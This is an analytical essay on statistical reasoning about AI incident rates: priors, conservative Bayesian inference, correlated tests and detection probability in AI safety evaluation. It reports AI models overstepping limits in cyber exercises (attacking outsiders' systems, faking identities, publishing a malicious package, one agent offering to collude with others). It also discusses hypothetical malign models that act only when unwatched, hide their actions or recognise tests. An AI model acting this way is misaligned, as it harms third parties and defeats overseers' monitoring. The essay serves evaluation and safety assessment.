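Finding the cause of an incident can help investigators judge cases they haven't seen. An engineer who traces a crash to a cracked bolt learns something about every aircraft with the same bolt. Anthropic realised it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted limits, and has since added one to its tests. But it could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which makes it harder to predict where else the problem might appear.

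A close investigation might also reveal a hostile aim in a model whose incident looked benign. Suppose investigators would find some trace of such an aim in 60 per cent of a hostile model's incidents, independently each time, and would never find one in a model without it. Four investigations would then be 39 times as likely to find nothing if the model had no hostile aim than if it had one. Anthropic has examined only three of its incidents in depth, which would reduce that figure to about 16. But if investigators would find a trace only 5 per cent of the time, the figure would be only 1.2 even after four investigations.

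## How much does the answer depend on prior belief?

When failures are few, the prior can matter more than the data. Suppose three investigations have cut the odds of a hostile aim by a factor of about 16. Someone who started at a probability of 50 per cent should now be at about 6 per cent, and someone who started at 1 per cent should be at about 0.06 per cent.

### Laplace's rule of succession

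Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, gave an early formula for combining a prior with a record of runs. Suppose we know only that a run can pass or fail, and we treat every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k failures in n runs, the probability that the next run fails is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, we get the same estimate as if we had added two imaginary runs to the record, one pass and one failure. After 100 clean runs, the chance of failure on the next run is then 1/102, or about 1 per cent. With one failure in the 100 runs, it is 2/102, or about 2 per cent.

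Laplace applied the rule to five thousand years of sunrises, about 1.8 million of them, and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. Critics ridiculed this, but the rule is meant for people who don't understand why the sun rises, and Laplace had added that the odds are far better for someone who does.

Treating every rate as equally likely is called a uniform prior, and it belongs to a larger family, the beta distributions. A beta prior has two settings, a and b, and carries as much information as having already seen a failures in a + b runs. To update it, we add the real failures and the real runs to the imaginary ones, so the chance that the next run fails becomes

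(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1. Some statisticians represent ignorance by setting both to one half, which gives the Jeffreys prior, and others set both at or close to zero. The choice makes little difference when the record contains plenty of failures, but it affects the estimated malign share of incidents a great deal because that record is tiny. The table shows the chance that the next incident will be malign, first after Anthropic's four benign incidents and then with the AISI case added as a malign one. The calculations assume that these incidents were a random sample, which they were not.

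| Prior for the malign share | After 4 benign incidents | After 4 benign and 1 malign |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = b = 1) | 17% | 29% |
| Jeffreys (a = b = 0.5) | 10% | 25% |
| Close to zero (a = b = 0.01) | 0.25% | 20% |
| Informed (a = 1, b = 99) | 0.96% | 1.9% |

The first three priors are meant to express ignorance, yet after four benign incidents their answers differ by a factor of 67. This is because when k is zero, the numerator is a, which comes entirely from the prior. One malign incident changes the numerator to a + 1, and the three answers are then within a factor of 1.5 of each other. The informed prior's answer barely changes in either case, because its 100 imaginary incidents outweigh five real ones.

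*The BUGS Book*, a guide to Bayesian statistics, suggests that if the choice of vague prior affects the answer, there are too few data to support a robust conclusion by themselves, and the analyst should stop trying to use an uninformative prior. However, *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) favours the uniform prior over other vague priors.

The uniform prior gives a 50 per cent chance that the system fails more than half the time, which hardly anyone would believe of a product about to go on sale. After n trials without a failure, this prior gives a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below about 3/(n + 1), which is almost the same as the rule of three. So someone who reads a 95 per cent confidence bound as a 95 per cent probability is reasoning roughly as if they had started from the uniform prior, and they may not notice.

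*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* applies a more considered prior to the new contrast agent. The agent had caused no reactions in 167 patients, so the rule of three gave an upper bound of 1.8 per cent. Suppose doctors had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, which caused reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients, and were 95 per cent sure that the new agent's rate was below 0.75 per cent. These beliefs carry as much information as 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the expected rate falls to 0.022 per cent, and the doctors can be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is below 0.11 per cent.

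That bound is about one-sixteenth of the one given by the rule of three, with no additional patients. The improvement depends on the belief that the new agent resembles the old one, and would not be real if the new agent worked differently. An AI developer who bases a prior on earlier models takes a similar risk.

### Models that wait

A single failure rate poorly describes a model that might have a hidden aim, so we can compare two dispositions instead. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being malign. A malign model visibly misbehaves with probability q at each opportunity, and a benign one never does. The odds that the model is malign start at 1 to 9, and each opportunity that passes without visible misbehaviour multiplies them by 1 − q.

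| Malign model misbehaves once in | Chance it is malign after 100 quiet opportunities | After 10,000 | Quiet opportunities needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 opportunities | 3.9% | almost zero | 239 |
| 1,000 opportunities | 9.1% | 0.0005% | 2,397 |
| 10,000 opportunities | 9.9% | 3.9% | 23,978 |
| 1 million opportunities | just under 10% | 9.9% | about 2.4 million |

A hundred opportunities without misbehaviour are quite informative about a malign model that misbehaves once in 100, but almost worthless as evidence about one that misbehaves once in 10,000. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of opportunities (n) times the malign model's rate of misbehaviour (q), which is how many times we would have expected it to misbehave by now. If n × q is three, a malign model would have shown no misbehaviour only about 5 per cent of the time, and the probability that the model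 is malign falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If n × q is one hundredth, as in the 1-in-10,000 case, the probability stays close to 10 per cent.

Suppose that a malign model acts only when it is sure that nobody is watching, and that such a chance comes up once in a million runs. After 100,000 quiet runs, the probability that the model is malign falls only from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent. If the chance can never come up in testing, the probability stays at 10 per cent even after a billion runs.

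Overseers don't usually know which kind of malign model to worry about. Suppose they split the 10 per cent equally between an impulsive model, which misbehaves once in 100 opportunities, and a patient one, which never misbehaves in testing. After 100 quiet opportunities, the total probability of a malign model is 7.1 per cent. After 1,000 it is 5.3 per cent, and it won't fall any further. By then the testing has almost ruled out the impulsive model, and the probability of the patient one has risen from 5 to 5.3 per cent.

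That small rise can lead people to a much worse argument. At a congressional hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out to the California politician Earl Warren that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign of all, since it suggested that saboteurs were waiting to strike together. By that reasoning, an act of sabotage would have been evidence against a plot. Yudkowsky (2007) answers in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* that a community with no saboteurs is even more likely to commit no sabotage than one whose saboteurs are waiting, so the lack of sabotage should have made Warren less worried.

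Readers of the essay objected that Warren might have been comparing a disorganised group with a disciplined one. The lack of sabotage does favour a disciplined group over a disorganised one, just as quiet runs favour the patient model over the impulsive one. But it favours an innocent group over a disorganised one by the same factor. In the example of the two malign models, quiet runs raise the probability that the model is benign from 90 to almost 95 per cent.

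If a hypothesis makes certain signs more likely, not seeing them is evidence against it. That evidence is strong only if we would expect to have seen several signs by now were the hypothesis true.

The absence of incidents can even count against a model if benign models are more likely to cause them. Suppose that a benign model does something reckless in one run in 1,000, while a malign model causes no incidents because it is careful to avoid attention. After 1,000 runs without an incident, the probability that the model is malign would rise from 10 to 23 per cent. These rates are invented, and a real malign model might well be reckless too. But a record with no malign incidents is reassuring however benign models behave, while the significance of a record with no incidents at all depends on how often benign models cause them.

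### Finding the worst prior

Few people could defend a complete prior. An engineer might be able to justify 75 per cent confidence that a system meets its design goal, but have no idea how to divide the other 25 per cent among the higher failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only the beliefs that assessors can justify. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs would leave the assessor least confident after seeing the test results.

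*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a safety system that acts only on demand, like a reactor's emergency shutdown. It may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Its developers aimed for one in 100,000, and an assessor is 75 per cent confident that they succeeded.

The worst prior has only two points. It puts the 75 per cent at exactly one failure in 100,000, because any better system would be more likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 25 per cent just above one in 10,000, because a system that barely misses the requirement is the unacceptable system most likely to pass the tests. After n clean demands, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the requirement is

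0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

This is 88 per cent after 10,000 clean demands and 99 per cent after about 39,000. No other prior consistent with the assessor's one belief gives a lower figure.

### Why more clean runs can reduce confidence

The calculation still assumes that the demands are independent. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption with a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure follows another. If a failure makes another failure more likely, failures come in clusters and so do successes. For example, a driverless car might make one mistake after another in a snowstorm. The assessor only has to say how likely it is that the demands are related in this way.

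The table uses the same safety system and requirement. In the last column, the assessor gives a 5 per cent chance that outcomes cluster.

| Clean demands | Worst-case confidence, certain of independence | Worst-case confidence, 5% chance of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 85% |
| 300,000 | almost 100% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | less than 0.1% |

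With a little doubt about whether failures are independent, confidence peaks at about 90 per cent and then collapses as the record grows, even though the system has never failed. This happens because failures might be so clustered that every demand has the same outcome as the first. A system like that with a failure rate of just over one in 10,000 has about a 99.99 per cent chance of passing a million demands, since it only has to pass the first. A system that meets the design goal exactly, with independent failures at a rate of one in 100,000, would pass a million demands only about once in 22,000 attempts. A perfect record that long therefore favours the clustered system, which misses the goal, over the independent one, which meets it.

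No real system works quite like this, but Salako and Zhao mention several practical faults with the same effect. The test inputs may happen to be easy. The program that generates them may never produce inputs that cause failures, or the oracle that judges the responses may miss failures. An AI model that recognised tests and behaved well in all of them would have the same effect. In each case, further clean runs have the same flaw as the earlier ones.

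Very small doubts about independence can have a large effect. In another of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor assumes independence, the worst-case 99 per cent bound on the failure rate is about one in 21,000. If the assessor gives clustering a probability of just 0.35 per cent, the bound rises to one in ten.

A companion paper by Salako and Zhao, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), gives the assessor a complete prior for the failure rate and leaves open only the nature of the dependence. It compares three assessors who all expect one failure in 10,000 on average, but who start with 60, 63 and 83 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Each assigns a 5 per cent chance to clustering. As the clean record grows, their worst-case confidence at first closely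 follows the ordinary calculation, for longest in the case of the most confident assessor. It then peaks and falls towards zero for all three. Salako and Zhao prove that any doubt about clustering, however small, eventually has this effect. Suspecting that failures and successes tend to alternate makes no noticeable difference when the record is clean.

### How a failure can help

A few failures can prevent this collapse. A record with both successes and failures rules out a system in which every demand has the same outcome as the first. The worst remaining explanations involve weaker clustering, and they become less plausible as successes accumulate. Confidence can then approach certainty, as Salako and Zhao show for a driverless car that has to be as safe as a human driver.

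A smoke alarm that has been silent for ten years may never have been exposed to smoke, or its battery may be dead. If it once went off over burnt toast, its silence the rest of the time is stronger evidence that there was no smoke. Similarly, the incidents that Anthropic found show that its scan can detect at least some incidents, but not that it could detect a model hiding its actions.

Each failure still greatly increases the number of successes needed to reach a given level of confidence, and consecutive failures increase it further. A record with failures has an advantage over a clean one only after a very long test, and only because the clean record doesn't rule out a disturbing explanation.

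### When testing is futile

The collapse can also be avoided if the system might have no faults at all. Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70 per cent confident that it is perfect. A perfect system is certain to produce a clean record of any length, so more clean runs can never reduce confidence. But they can't distinguish it from a flawed system whose test results are all the same, either. However long the test, worst-case confidence can't rise above roughly

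(chance of no faults) / (chance of no faults + chance of clustering)

An assessor who gives clustering a 5 per cent chance can reach 95 per cent confidence only if they were already about 95 per cent confident that the system had no faults, in which case the tests have added nothing. If the chance of clustering is 1 per cent, an initial confidence of about 19 per cent is enough. Evidence that the tests are varied and the oracle works can therefore raise confidence more than any number of additional runs.

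Failures can also make testing futile. If the record contains a few isolated failures, and the assessor initially thought clustering at least as likely as the system meeting its design goal, worst-case confidence is zero no matter how many successes follow. The assessor's initial belief in the system was too weak to rule out the bad explanations. Salako and Zhao advise assessors in this position to look for stronger evidence before testing.

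Modern AI models are probably among the systems that can't be perfect. Salako and Zhao put driverless cars in that group because their software relies on imperfect machine learning. AI agents rely on it too. If so, a very long clean record could eventually reduce an agent's worst-case rating, unless its developer had separate evidence that the tests could have revealed a failure.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

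Conservative inference can require many more clean runs, even when everyone agrees that runs are independent. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many clean demands would justify 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then suppose that the assessor can defend only two of the beliefs implied by that prior: the chance that the failure rate is below one in a million and the chance that it is below one in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with those two beliefs requires 46,861 clean demands, about ten times as many.

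A single failure raises the total to 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst one. The failure still counts as evidence in both calculations, even if engineers have fixed its cause. Starting again from zero after the fix would require only 4,602 more failure-free demands, so it would always be the more lenient policy.

Critics can reasonably complain that these figures reflect a prior nobody holds, since the worst prior puts all its probability on a few exact failure rates and none on the rates in between. The results can also look absurd. If an assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges and then sees one failure, the worst-case chance that the software will handle future demands correctly is zero, even after a million successes.

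Salako and Muhammad call this reaction misguided. They use the worst prior to show which unfavourable conclusions the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out, not to represent anyone's actual opinion. An assessor who dislikes the result can add more beliefs, with evidence for them. To avoid the zero, the assessor needs good grounds to think the software is very reliable but not perfect. As the assessor adds detail, the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

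This is a good defence of the method as a check on a safety claim. For anyone who accepts the assessor's stated beliefs and statistical model, a claim that holds under the worst prior doesn't depend on a convenient choice of prior. But a system may still be safe even if the claim fails this check. The zero in the extreme example mostly reflects how little the assessor was willing to say in advance.

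Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that cautious figures can backfire in later decisions, a concern that grew out of a case in Smith's family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her suspected disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. To work out the chance that she had it, Smith needed to know how often the test gave false positives, but it had not yet given any.

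The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than about one in 4,300. At that rate, the chance that the baby had the disorder was just under 2 per cent. Smith and colleagues instead used a prior based on what medical experts knew about the test, which gave an expected false-positive rate of one in 14,000 and a 5.3 per cent chance of the disorder. Using the higher false-positive rate to be cautious therefore understated the baby's risk. An AI company could make the same mistake with a monitor that has never raised a false alarm. If it assumed a high false-alarm rate to be safe, it would take the first alarm less seriously than it should.

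Salako and Muhammad accept part of this point. They describe conservatism as relative, because the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. An assessor therefore has to search for the worst prior again for each new claim. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the whole range of plausible failure rates, with a probability for each, to weigh the benefits against the possible harm. A regulator checking the company's safety claim has more reason to ask for the worst case, since the company chose the prior and gains if the regulator accepts it.

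## Which trials count, and how many are independent?

A company can change how safe a model looks more by choosing which trials to count in the denominator than by choosing the prior. In figures from 2026, the rate of bad runs ranges from one in 69 million to 82 per cent.

| Runs counted | Bad runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's September scan | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
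| Transcripts in that scan with signs of internet access | 7 of 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Cybersecurity tests in the July review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 with internet access | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated exercises, Mythos 5 | about 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 | 123 of 150 | 82% |

The first three rows pool several models, and Mythos 5 produced only one of the bad runs in them. The definition of a bad run also varies. But a single model with a fixed tendency to misbehave could produce a range this wide, because the rows differ so much in how often a run gave the model an opportunity to do so.

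### Runs without an opportunity

If a model can misbehave only when it has an opportunity, then

rate over all runs = share of runs with an opportunity × rate per opportunity

If models misbehave in 21 per cent of opportunities, seven bad runs would require only about 33 opportunities among the 481 million transcripts. If there were 10,000 opportunities, the models misbehaved in about one in 1,400. We can't tell from the scan alone how many opportunities there were.

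Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the September report, describes the scan as intentionally broad. The scan covered training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a model starts for part of a job. One job can therefore produce several transcripts. The runs in the four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the amount of exposure also varies widely between transcripts.

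A run without an opportunity provides no evidence about what the model would do if it had one. Suppose a model completes 10,000 clean runs, of which 20 contain an opportunity. The 95 per cent upper bound on the incident rate is 0.03 per cent for all runs but 14 per cent for runs with an opportunity. Another 10,000 clean runs without an opportunity would halve the first bound and leave the second unchanged.

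The first bound is right for someone who wants to know how often harm will occur if people keep using the model in the same way. Uneventful runs count in full toward it because they show how rarely the dangerous conditions arise. Someone who plans to give the model open internet access and harder tasks needs the second bound.

### What each test measured

AISI ran its exercises on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. This mistake does not fully explain the bad behaviour, since some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

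Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The pooled rate of ten in 122 describes none of these models well. The five models with no incidents averaged about nine runs each, and nine runs without an incident give an upper bound of 28 per cent on a model's incident rate, which is higher than the 21 per cent observed for Mythos 5. The tests therefore don't show that any one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

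In Anthropic's simulated exercise, an AI model called an automated auditor set up the situation and invented the responses to the tested model's actions. The task was a capture-the-flag challenge with no solution inside the stated scope. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, publishing a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of severely harmful runs, 12 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5 and just over 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

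These rates are probably somewhat high, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. They also may not apply to real systems, because in every harmful run the model correctly treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is better evidence than the absolute rates, because all the models faced the same kind of auditor.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested a similar behaviour in 100 simulated scenarios. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, as a long-running agent might have. The researchers recorded how far each model went, from looking into an outsider's project to trying to deliver malicious code. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent.

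The two newer models therefore scored around 30 per cent in one exercise and 1 per cent or less in the other. Some of this gap probably comes from different definitions of a bad run. Anthropic counted a fake identity alone as severe harm, while Järviniemi and colleagues treated it as only an intermediate stage. In their scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 per cent of runs and tried to deliver malicious code in only 8 per cent.

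Even "impossible hacking task" is too broad a description of an opportunity. Anthropic built another such task, based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic kept the necessary attacks simple so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. One possible reason is that the instructions for this task said that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count.

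A run may also be clean because the model was unable to misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' reasoning in runs that stopped short of an attack. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical barriers as its reasons for stopping. When Mythos 5 stopped, it also mostly cited obstacles, such as being unable to register an account. Claude Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's clean record is weaker evidence of restraint than Claude Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacking is easier.

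Some trials also end too early to count in full. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 wrote so much that the run ended early, because it had reached the limit on how much text it could process. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 4.8's rates could have been higher in longer runs.

### Testing a system as people will use it

A system's operational profile lists the kinds of work it will receive and how often it will receive each one. To estimate the system's failure rate in use directly, testers have to draw their tests at random from this profile. Salako and Zhao assume this kind of sampling in their calculations.

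| Kind of work | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per million runs of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Network access, solvable task | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Network access, impossible task | 0.1% | 1 in 5 | 200 |

This system fails about once in 5,000 runs of ordinary use. Testers who left out the impossible tasks would estimate about one failure in a million. Testers who gave each kind of work a third of their runs would find a failure rate of nearly 7 per cent. Both estimates would be wrong for ordinary use, however many runs they did.

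Testers can instead test each kind of work separately and weight the results by its share of use, so they don't have to wait for rare conditions to turn up by chance. For example, 300 clean runs on impossible tasks would give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate for those tasks. Since they make up a thousandth of use, they would cause at most one failure in 100,000 runs overall. Testers sampling from ordinary use would need about 300,000 runs to include 300 impossible tasks.

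The weights have to come from records of actual use. If the conditions in Anthropic's exercise arise in one ordinary run in 1,000, a rate of 82 per cent per opportunity means about one harmful run in 1,200. If they arise in one run in 10 million, it means about one in 12 million. Repeating the exercise can't show which frequency is closer to the truth. The weighting is also harder because the auditor adjusts the situation to provoke the model, which ordinary users mostly don't do.

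### How one run can affect another

According to Salako and Zhao, it can be reasonable to treat tests as independent when demands are rare and both the system and its surroundings reset between them. An AI model usually starts each run without memory of the last, but the internet does not reset between runs. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. During one of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" in the real company's system. Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them there.

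Several runs can also fail from the same cause, as the four Opus 4.7 runs did. Even the separate incidents all began in exercises from one builder, and two of the models reached the internet by the same route. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. These seven bad runs are therefore much weaker evidence than seven failures in unrelated exercises from seven builders would be.

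Actions within a single run may not be independent either. When Anthropic replayed a run from the point where its internal research model had stopped attacking, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 500 actions about 94 per cent of the time. But if a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is more likely.

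### Effective sample size

Testers who run the same scenario many times can estimate how many independent runs would give them as much information. Suppose they run each scenario m times, for n runs in total, and score each run 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Each score has variance σ², and scores from two runs of the same scenario have correlation ρ. We assume that runs of different scenarios are independent.

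The total score for one scenario has a variance made up of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². This adds up to

mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

There are n/m scenarios, so the variance of the total score across all of them is nσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The failure rate is that total divided by n, so we divide the variance by n²:

variance of the failure rate = σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / n

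With independent runs, the variance would be σ² divided by the number of runs. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that gives the same variance:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, every run counts as an independent trial. If ρ is 1, all runs of a scenario have the same result, so only the number of scenarios matters. ρ would be about 0.5 if the system failed in 85 per cent of runs for half the scenarios and in 15 per cent for the other half.

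Suppose testers do 100 runs on each of 10 scenarios, so m is 100, and suppose ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. The table shows how that number changes if they spread the 1,000 runs differently, with the same correlation.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
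| 10 | 100,000 | 1 million | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Repeating the same 10 scenarios cannot raise the effective sample size above 10/ρ, which is 20 here. If all 1,000 runs were clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent, while 20 independent clean runs would give 14 per cent.

That second bound is only a rough guide, because the formula describes how precisely we can estimate a failure rate, not how likely a clean record is. Testers also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, since every run has the same result. They would have to estimate it from another model that sometimes fails in the same scenarios, or from a milder behaviour that occurs more often. An assessor who can't do either could use the conservative Bayesian methods described earlier.

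Järviniemi and colleagues ran Mythos 5 five times in each of their 100 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, those 500 runs are worth at least 100 independent ones, and 167 if runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. With 167 runs, the 95 per cent margin of error around the 60 per cent rate grows from about 4 percentage points to 7, which makes little practical difference. In a separate experiment, the same team replayed the original incident 225 times per model with various edits. Each model's replays share one scenario, so at a correlation of 0.5 they are worth no more than two independent runs as evidence about other situations.

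A large difference between models can remain clear even when runs are dependent. If Anthropic's 150 runs per model had covered 15 scenarios ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, they would give about as much information as 27 independent runs. Mythos 5, at 82 per cent, would still be clearly worse than Opus 5, at 31 per cent. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, at 33 per cent, could easily be chance even if all the runs were independent.

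The discount applies only to conclusions about scenarios outside the test. To estimate a model's failure rate in those 10 scenarios, all 1,000 runs count, as long as they don't influence each other. But 100 scenarios from the same automated pipeline may share the same unrealistic features. If they do, the formula would overstate how much we can learn from them about scenarios written by someone else.

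### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a security firm wants to know how often Mythos 5 would take unsanctioned action against outsiders if the firm used it in hacking exercises with open internet access and no cyber filters. The firm could choose a denominator in five steps.

1. **Define the failure, the model and the conditions before looking at the results.** The firm is asking about one model in one kind of work. This rules out the 481 million transcripts, which cover several models and mostly different work.
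2. **Decide whether the question is about use or about opportunities.** To find out how often failures will occur in the exercises as a whole, the firm should include the uneventful runs. To find out what Mythos 5 does once a task becomes impossible, it should count only the runs where that happened.
3. **Define opportunities without using the outcome.** If the firm counted only runs in which a model had lost its target and then found an outsider's system to attack, it could push the rate close to 100 per cent. It should also be careful with conditions that the model can create for itself. When the early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target, for example, that mistake was part of how the model behaved.
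4. **Choose a unit that gives each trial similar exposure.** If some exercises last ten minutes and others thirty hours, failures per hour may be more useful than failures per run.
5. **Count the separate scenarios and discount repeated runs.** The firm should use the number of scenarios, and any evidence about how similar their results are, to estimate the effective sample size.

AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 are the closest match to the firm's question, and all of them count, including the 34 without unsanctioned action. If the runs didn't influence each other, the failure rate on AISI's two ranges is between about 10 and 36 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The runs provide much less information about new exercises. If they were split evenly between the two ranges and ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as four independent runs. One failure in four independent runs would be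 consistent with rates as high as 75 per cent. The firm would learn more about its own exercises by running 20 different ones once each than by repeating AISI's two a thousand times.

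## Which incidents get observed at all?

Even when the right runs are counted, an incident rate can be too low, because people can count only the incidents they know about. When Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, it knew of none of the incidents it later reported, although all seven bad runs had already taken place. Six of them were among the 141,006 runs in the review. Someone who had assumed that none of those runs was bad would have calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of at most 2.1 bad runs per 100,000, but the review found 4.3.

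### From occurrence to disclosure

An incident has to pass four filters before an outsider can count it. The system running the model has to log what the model did, a monitor or a person has to flag the log as suspicious, a reviewer has to read it and recognise an incident, and the company has to disclose it. The detection probability, d, is the chance that an incident passes every filter between it and the person counting. Only the first three filters apply when the company's own staff are counting.

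Incidents can be missed at any of these points. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its monitoring was weakest for tests built by outside firms, where all four incidents occurred. If a company reviews a random tenth of its transcripts, d can't be higher than 10 per cent, however good the reviewers are.

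Reviewers can also dismiss a monitor's correct warnings. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. Reviewers could make the same mistake with a warning about an incident.

Victims did not provide a second chance of detection in these incidents. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three cases, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package automatically, but Anthropic discovered the incident only through its own review.

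If each run produces an incident with probability p, it produces a recorded incident with probability p × d. A clean record therefore limits p × d to about 3/n, which gives an upper bound on p of

3 / (nd)

If a scan detects only half of all incidents, the upper bound on their rate doubles. Anthropic's September scan gave a bound of about 0.6 malign incidents per 100 million transcripts, assuming that it would detect every one. If it detects only one in 20, the bound is about 12 per 100 million, and if it can't detect any, there is no bound. Tests need to be longer by the same factor. At a detection probability of 5 per cent, demonstrating a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 60,000 clean runs instead of 3,000.

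A change in d can also look like a change in the model. After July, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring, which reviews transcripts after a run has finished, to most of its internal use of advanced agents. If better monitoring raises d from 10 to 50 per cent, the company will record five times as many incidents even if its models behave as before. To someone comparing the two years, the models would appear to have got worse.

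### When malign incidents are harder to detect

So far we have assumed that d is the same for every incident. A model that hides its actions will probably be harder to catch than one that accesses a stranger's server by mistake and records in its notes what it is doing. The table gives invented figures for each filter.

| Filter | Benign incidents that pass | Malign incidents that pass |
|---|---|---|
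| The system logs the run | 99% | 80% |
| A monitor flags the log | 96% | 20% |
| A reviewer recognises the incident | 97% | 40% |
| The company discloses it | 98% | 80% |
| All four | 90% | 5% |

No single filter in the malign column stops everything, but together they stop 95 per cent of malign incidents.

Suppose that half of 200 incidents are malign, and that 90 of the 100 benign incidents reach the record but only five of the 100 malign ones do. The record then contains 95 incidents, of which about 5 per cent are malign. Four incidents drawn from this record would all be benign about 81 per cent of the time. If malign and benign incidents were equally easy to detect, that would happen only about 6 per cent of the time.

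The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

recorded odds of malign to benign = true odds × (d for malign incidents / d for benign incidents)

We can use this rule to correct the upper bound on the malign share, which was 53 per cent after four benign incidents. That bound covers only recorded incidents, and corresponds to odds of about 1.1 to 1. Multiplying by 90/5, or 18, gives odds of about 20 to 1 for all incidents, so the upper bound on their malign share is 95 per cent.

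| Detection of malign incidents (benign: 90%) | Chance that four recorded incidents are all benign, if half of all incidents are malign | Upper bound on the malign share after four benign incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 53% |
| 45% | 20% | 69% |
| 9% | 68% | 92% |
| 5% | 81% | 95% |
| 0% | 100% | none |

If benign and malign incidents were equally likely to be detected, five benign incidents in a row would be enough to reject, at 95 per cent confidence, the hypothesis that half of all incidents are malign. If 90 per cent of benign incidents but only 5 per cent of malign ones were detected, it would take 56.

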